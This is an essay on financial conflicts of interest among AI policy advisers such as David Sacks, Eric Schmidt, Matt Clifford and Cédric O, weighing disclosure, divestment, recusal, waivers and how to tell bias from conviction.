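David Sacks, Eric Schmidt, Matt Clifford and Cédric O each had investments or a company that could gain from the policies they recommended. The conflict-of-interest accusations against Horizon, by contrast, concerned a foundation that said it wanted no profit. When the White House pushed Collin Burns out of the government's AI testing centre in April 2026 because he had worked at Anthropic, Sacks had already spent more than a year advising Donald Trump on AI while owning stakes in hundreds of technology companies.

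### Four advisers and what they stood to gain

Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, kept investing in AI while he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The Denver Gazette mentions his investment in Beacon, a freight company that uses AI. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) presented the commission's final recommendations to two House subcommittees in March 2021. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the commission boasted that many of its recommendations affected legislation almost immediately. A spokesperson told CNBC that Schmidt had followed every rule, according to an article reposted by Common Dreams (2024). Walter Shaub, an ethics specialist at the Project On Government Oversight, agreed that the investments were legal but thought Schmidt shouldn't have made them while leading the commission.

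Sacks became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. The job was unpaid, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI, Crypto Czar Faces ‘Tough Job’ to Promote Industries* (2024) points out that it carried no legal authority. He took it on condition that he could keep working at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025) counted 708 technology investments that he held directly or through Craft, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI.

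Sacks helped write Trump's AI Action Plan and negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. In July 2025 he and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in the Oval Office for selling chips to China, and Trump agreed before the meeting ended. Sacks also wrote most of Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, according to a Politico report cited in ExecutiveGov's *Top US Federal AI Officials*. Sacks said the job had cost him a lot of money, and his spokeswoman said that he had complied with the rules and that none of his holdings had benefited from the Emirates deal.

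In March 2026 Trump made Sacks co-chair of his council of science and technology advisers. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* reported that Sacks would keep his AI duties, but by July he was an outside adviser. In October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI work, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

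Clifford, the British investor who had helped to set up the AI taskforce, represented Rishi Sunak at the Bletchley summit. He told a House of Commons committee that he had then gone "back to private sector life". He later wrote an AI plan for the Labour government, which said it would carry out all 50 of the plan's measures (Nugent, 2025, *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister’s advisor on AI*). From January to June 2025 he was an unpaid adviser to the prime minister, Keir Starmer. He had interests in nearly 500 technology firms, according to a list that Democracy for Sale obtained through a freedom of information request and cites in *Revealed*.

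Clifford also argued that AI companies should be allowed to train their systems on copyrighted work. The film director Beeban Kidron complained that a government which listens only to people who would benefit from a policy "will hear that it is a great idea" (Kobie, *Who is Matt Clifford?*). The government said in its defence that Clifford had declared his interests and agreed precautions with the department's most senior official (Clark, 2025, *Matt Clifford*).

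Cédric O co-founded and advised Mistral, a French AI company, after serving as a French minister known for criticising the technology industry. He then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from regulatory requirements, according to *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. Lobbyists in Europe often defended such requests by appealing to the national interest in having local AI companies. The final act regulates general-purpose models, though the industry had tried to narrow which ones it covered.

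### Disclosure, divestment, recusal and waivers

US criminal law bars federal officials from working on a particular government matter that would directly and predictably affect their own investments. They can sell the investments (divestment) or stay out of the matter (recusal), or the government can give them a waiver to keep the investments and do the work anyway. Disclosure means reporting financial interests so that someone can check for conflicts.

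Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, and often the public can't see what an adviser has disclosed. The US government withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's disclosure when EPIC sought it. Schmidt's later disclosure to the House (2023) mentioned "numerous investments" but named only a few of the companies he directed or advised. Britain's technology department withheld Clifford's list of interests as commercially sensitive before Democracy for Sale obtained it. *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that his public register had also left out his role at a £40 million AI fund.

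Published forms can also mislead. Sacks's filings classified 438 of his AI-related investments as software or hardware, although 41 of the companies have "AI" in their names. The filings don't give the value of the stakes he kept or the dates he sold others, so nobody outside government can use them to work out whether he profited from a decision.

Divestment does more, because an adviser can't profit from shares he no longer owns. Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency and related investments, of which at least $85 million was Sacks's own, according to Weiss (2025). They also agreed to sell stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI. But stakes in private start-ups are hard to sell quickly, and Sacks kept hundreds of them. An adviser may also sell too late. Clifford sold his shares in Faculty, a British AI company, but *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (Department for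 Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024) recorded the sale only in February 2025, after he had written the government's plan. An adviser who divests also still has the same friends and former partners, and perhaps the same hopes of a future job.

Recusal works well for narrow decisions. An adviser with shares in a company that sells software to hospitals can stay out of health policy, as Clifford said he had done in the case of Accurx, a health technology firm. Recusal works badly for someone who advises on the whole AI industry, because he would have to stay out of most of his job. The law also applies only to particular matters, so an official can still work on broad policies that affect many industries at once.

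Sacks needed waivers because his job and his investments overlapped so much. The White House said he stayed out of matters that could affect his interests until he had sold them or received a waiver. The Times dates his AI waiver to March 2025, but Connie Loizos, in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, dates it to June. If the June date is right, he negotiated the Emirates deal in May without that waiver, and would have had to rely on his sales of shares and on the argument that the deal didn't affect what he still owned.

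The legal test for such a waiver is whether the official's interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of his work. White House lawyers reasoned that Sacks's remaining stakes in private cryptocurrency companies were under 3.8 per cent of his investment assets. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, asked for the total value of those assets. As an illustration, 3.8 per cent of $1 billion is $38 million. The test allows a billionaire to keep a stake that would disqualify almost anybody else, although the percentage has some relevance because a very rich man may well care less about $38 million than most people would.

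Sacks said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. The law only requires the White House to consult the office, and Warren couldn't tell what advice it had given. Trump had fired the office's director. In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University, called the waivers a "sham" and compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance.

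Sacks also benefited from the looser ethics rules for special government employees, which exist because the work is supposed to be temporary. These employees may work for the government on no more than 130 days in any 365, and any day with more than trivial work counts, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2025). Sacks had said he would spend half his time in Washington. Half of a year's 260 weekdays is 130, so his days in Washington alone would have reached the limit, before counting any government work he did from California.

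### What experts said about company influence

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about how companies influence American policy. They held 17 interviews: two with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with people at European or British organisations. They invited nobody who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The table lists the six channels that the experts most often called important.

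| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials at meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund researchers whose work reaches officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or publicise favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
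| Media capture | Companies sponsor coverage and build ties with journalists | 7 |

These numbers show what experts noticed, which may differ from what changed policy. Wei and colleagues showed every expert a list of possible channels before asking which mattered most, so the list may have prompted some answers. They also didn't choose the experts at random. Only four of them called donations and gifts important, and a repeat of the study might well find more after the super PAC spending of 2026.

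Schmidt and Sacks did something close to agenda-setting in their official jobs. A commission chair or White House adviser helps decide which questions a president or Congress will consider. He can therefore help an industry without asking for anything on its behalf, while a lobbyist first has to persuade someone like him.

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more that company influence would lead to weak rules or none than that large companies would use strict rules against smaller rivals. They also disagreed about what the rules should achieve. They suggested 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in most interviews. Without a shared goal, people can agree on what a company did but not on whether it was capture.

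One former congressional staffer said companies don't need to buy anyone's opinion because they can support academics who already agree with them, as donors can with think tanks. A president can likewise choose an adviser who already agrees with him, in which case the adviser's investments need not change the adviser's views.

### Jobs after government

An adviser with no investments may still hope to work for the industry later. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules, for their contacts. In September 2026, 15 months after he left Starmer's staff, Clifford took a job managing international affairs at Anthropic. He also resigned as chair of Aria, Britain's publicly funded research agency, after the MP Chi Onwurah said keeping both jobs would be a "clear conflict of interest" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair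 over Anthropic role*). He agreed to stay as chair until November, with safeguards, while the government looked for a replacement. None of this shows that he was thinking of Anthropic when he wrote the government's plan.

Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* examined the next jobs of 27 former chief AI officers, who manage how federal agencies use AI. It found that the post mostly reinforced their existing careers. This is mild evidence against the idea that officials commonly use such posts to switch to better-paid careers.

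A sample of 27 leaves a lot of room for error. As an invented example, suppose nine of the 27 had joined AI companies. If they were a random sample of such officials, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 52 per cent. Even if none had, the true share could be about 10 per cent. Chief AI officers mostly buy and manage AI, so their later careers may be a poor guide to those of people who write rules for AI developers.

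Even a larger sample of later jobs wouldn't show whether officials were hoping for those jobs when they made their decisions, and a job offer can only influence an official who hopes for one beforehand. An official who came from a software company and always meant to go back has a reason to treat the company gently, yet his return would count as continuing an existing career. Another official might be lenient in the hope of an offer that never comes. To learn whether later jobs work as an incentive, researchers would have to check whether officials who later joined a supplier had treated it differently from similar officials who didn't. With 27 people, they could detect only a very large difference.

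### From a stake to harm

An adviser's financial stake causes harm only if it changes the advice, the advice then changes a decision, and the decision is worse as a result. Critics of Sacks and Clifford have documented the stakes much better than they have documented any of these steps.

Sacks advised selling chips to China, arguing that the ban helped Huawei by sending it Nvidia's customers. He may have been wrong, but Biden's Treasury officials and CSET's researchers, who didn't share his investments, had also wanted to keep some sales going.

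It is also unclear that he stood to gain much from the advice. The obvious winner was Nvidia, which the Times does not list among his holdings. The Times suggests that he would gain indirectly, because more chips abroad would expand the whole AI industry. That is possible, but exporting scarce chips could also make them more expensive for American start-ups, including some of Craft's. His advice on state laws fits his interests better. Marc Andreessen called a patchwork of 50 state laws "a startup killer", and Craft owns many start-ups.

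Sacks's influence is easier to see than his bias. White House officials shelved the idea of an order against state AI laws the first few times he proposed it, so his persistence probably made a difference. But OpenAI, Google and Andreessen's firm had also lobbied for the order. Huang could already speak to Trump directly about chip sales, and Nvidia said its main contact was the commerce secretary. Trump might have made both decisions even if Sacks had had no financial stake in AI.

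Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who opposed Sacks's policies, said his bigger problem with Sacks was "his judgment". If Bannon was right, selling every share would not have improved Sacks's advice. A law professor with no investments but the same enthusiasm for AI could give a president the same recommendations and draw far fewer complaints.

Sacks has drawn the same inference about other people. In July 2026 he said that a push to restrict Chinese AI models mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly". Hashim (2026) reports in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* that he warned that autumn that the companies' calls for a slowdown could lead to "regulatory capture". OpenAI could make the same accusation against him, because start-ups like those in Craft's portfolio can save money by using Chinese models. Officials can't judge from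 either accusation whether the restriction would make anyone safer.

A financial stake can also do harm by making people distrust an adviser, even if it has no effect on the advice. A link with an unpopular movement can do the same. Kidron's complaint about Clifford gave artists a reason to dismiss Clifford's argument on copyright without deciding whether it was right.

### Whether to ban financial ties

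Governments can't easily do without people who know the industry, even though the companies that supply this expertise have their own interests, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. The former officials gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited the company, and legislators would have learned less by refusing to hear them.

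A ban on all ties would exclude a large part of the field. One expert compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, and said there were few credible leaders on AI policy who had no links with industry and wouldn't look for a job there after leaving government. The remaining candidates might know less, and some would depend on donors with strong opinions. Burns's removal shows how a government can lose people with technical knowledge under a strict rule.

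Shaub suggested that Schmidt could have published his full disclosure, or not invested in AI while he was chair. A narrower rule that banned only new AI investments would exclude hardly anyone, because an adviser could keep what he already owned and wait a year or two before buying more. The ban wouldn't cover existing stakes, so officials would still need to publish those, with a rough value and the dates of any sales.

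### Evidence that would distinguish bias from conviction

People often invest in an industry because they already believe in it. An investor who thinks AI will do enormous good will probably buy shares in AI companies and also oppose rules that might slow them down. Both the shares and the advice would then result from his belief about AI, so advice that favors his investments would be very little evidence of whether the shares had biased him.

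A request for a narrow exemption that fits an adviser's own company is better evidence of bias than a broad opinion in favour of light regulation. In an invented example, an official thinks an adviser is equally likely to be sincere or biased by his investments. If 90 per cent of sincere investors and 95 per cent of biased ones would recommend light regulation, hearing that recommendation should raise the official's estimate of bias only from 50 to 51 per cent. If 5 per cent of sincere investors and 40 per cent of biased ones would ask for an exemption that fits a company they own, hearing that request should raise the estimate to 89 per cent. By this reasoning, O's request for a provision that would exempt Mistral is more suspicious than Sacks's general support for the industry.

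It also helps to know whether an adviser's opinion or financial stake came first. O went from criticising technology companies to seeking lighter rules for Mistral after he co-founded it. Bias could explain the change, but he may also have changed his mind because France now had an AI company that strict rules could damage. Statements he made about foundation models before he joined Mistral would help show which explanation is right.

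Advice that goes against an adviser's own interests is evidence of conviction. Campaign for Accountability's *Tech Transparency Project Uncovers New Ties Between Eric Schmidt and Chinese AI* (2024) reports that while Schmidt led the commission and warned about China's use of AI, his foundation put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds into Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group. The watchdog presents this as hypocrisy, but his warnings also suggest that the investment did not soften his advice. This is weak evidence that he was unbiased in general, because the money belonged to a foundation and he had many American investments that could gain from competition with China.

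The best evidence of whether a stake biased an adviser would be his private recommendations from before and after he sold it. If he opposed a rule while he owned shares in the companies it covered, and grew more open to it soon after selling, bias would be a reasonable explanation, provided nothing else had changed. If the White House released Sacks's memos from early 2025 and the dates of his sales, they could allow this comparison for Meta, Amazon and xAI. Officials could also give the same question to specialists with similar experience but no stake, without telling them what the adviser recommended. If most of them agreed with him, his investments would be a poor reason to reject his advice.
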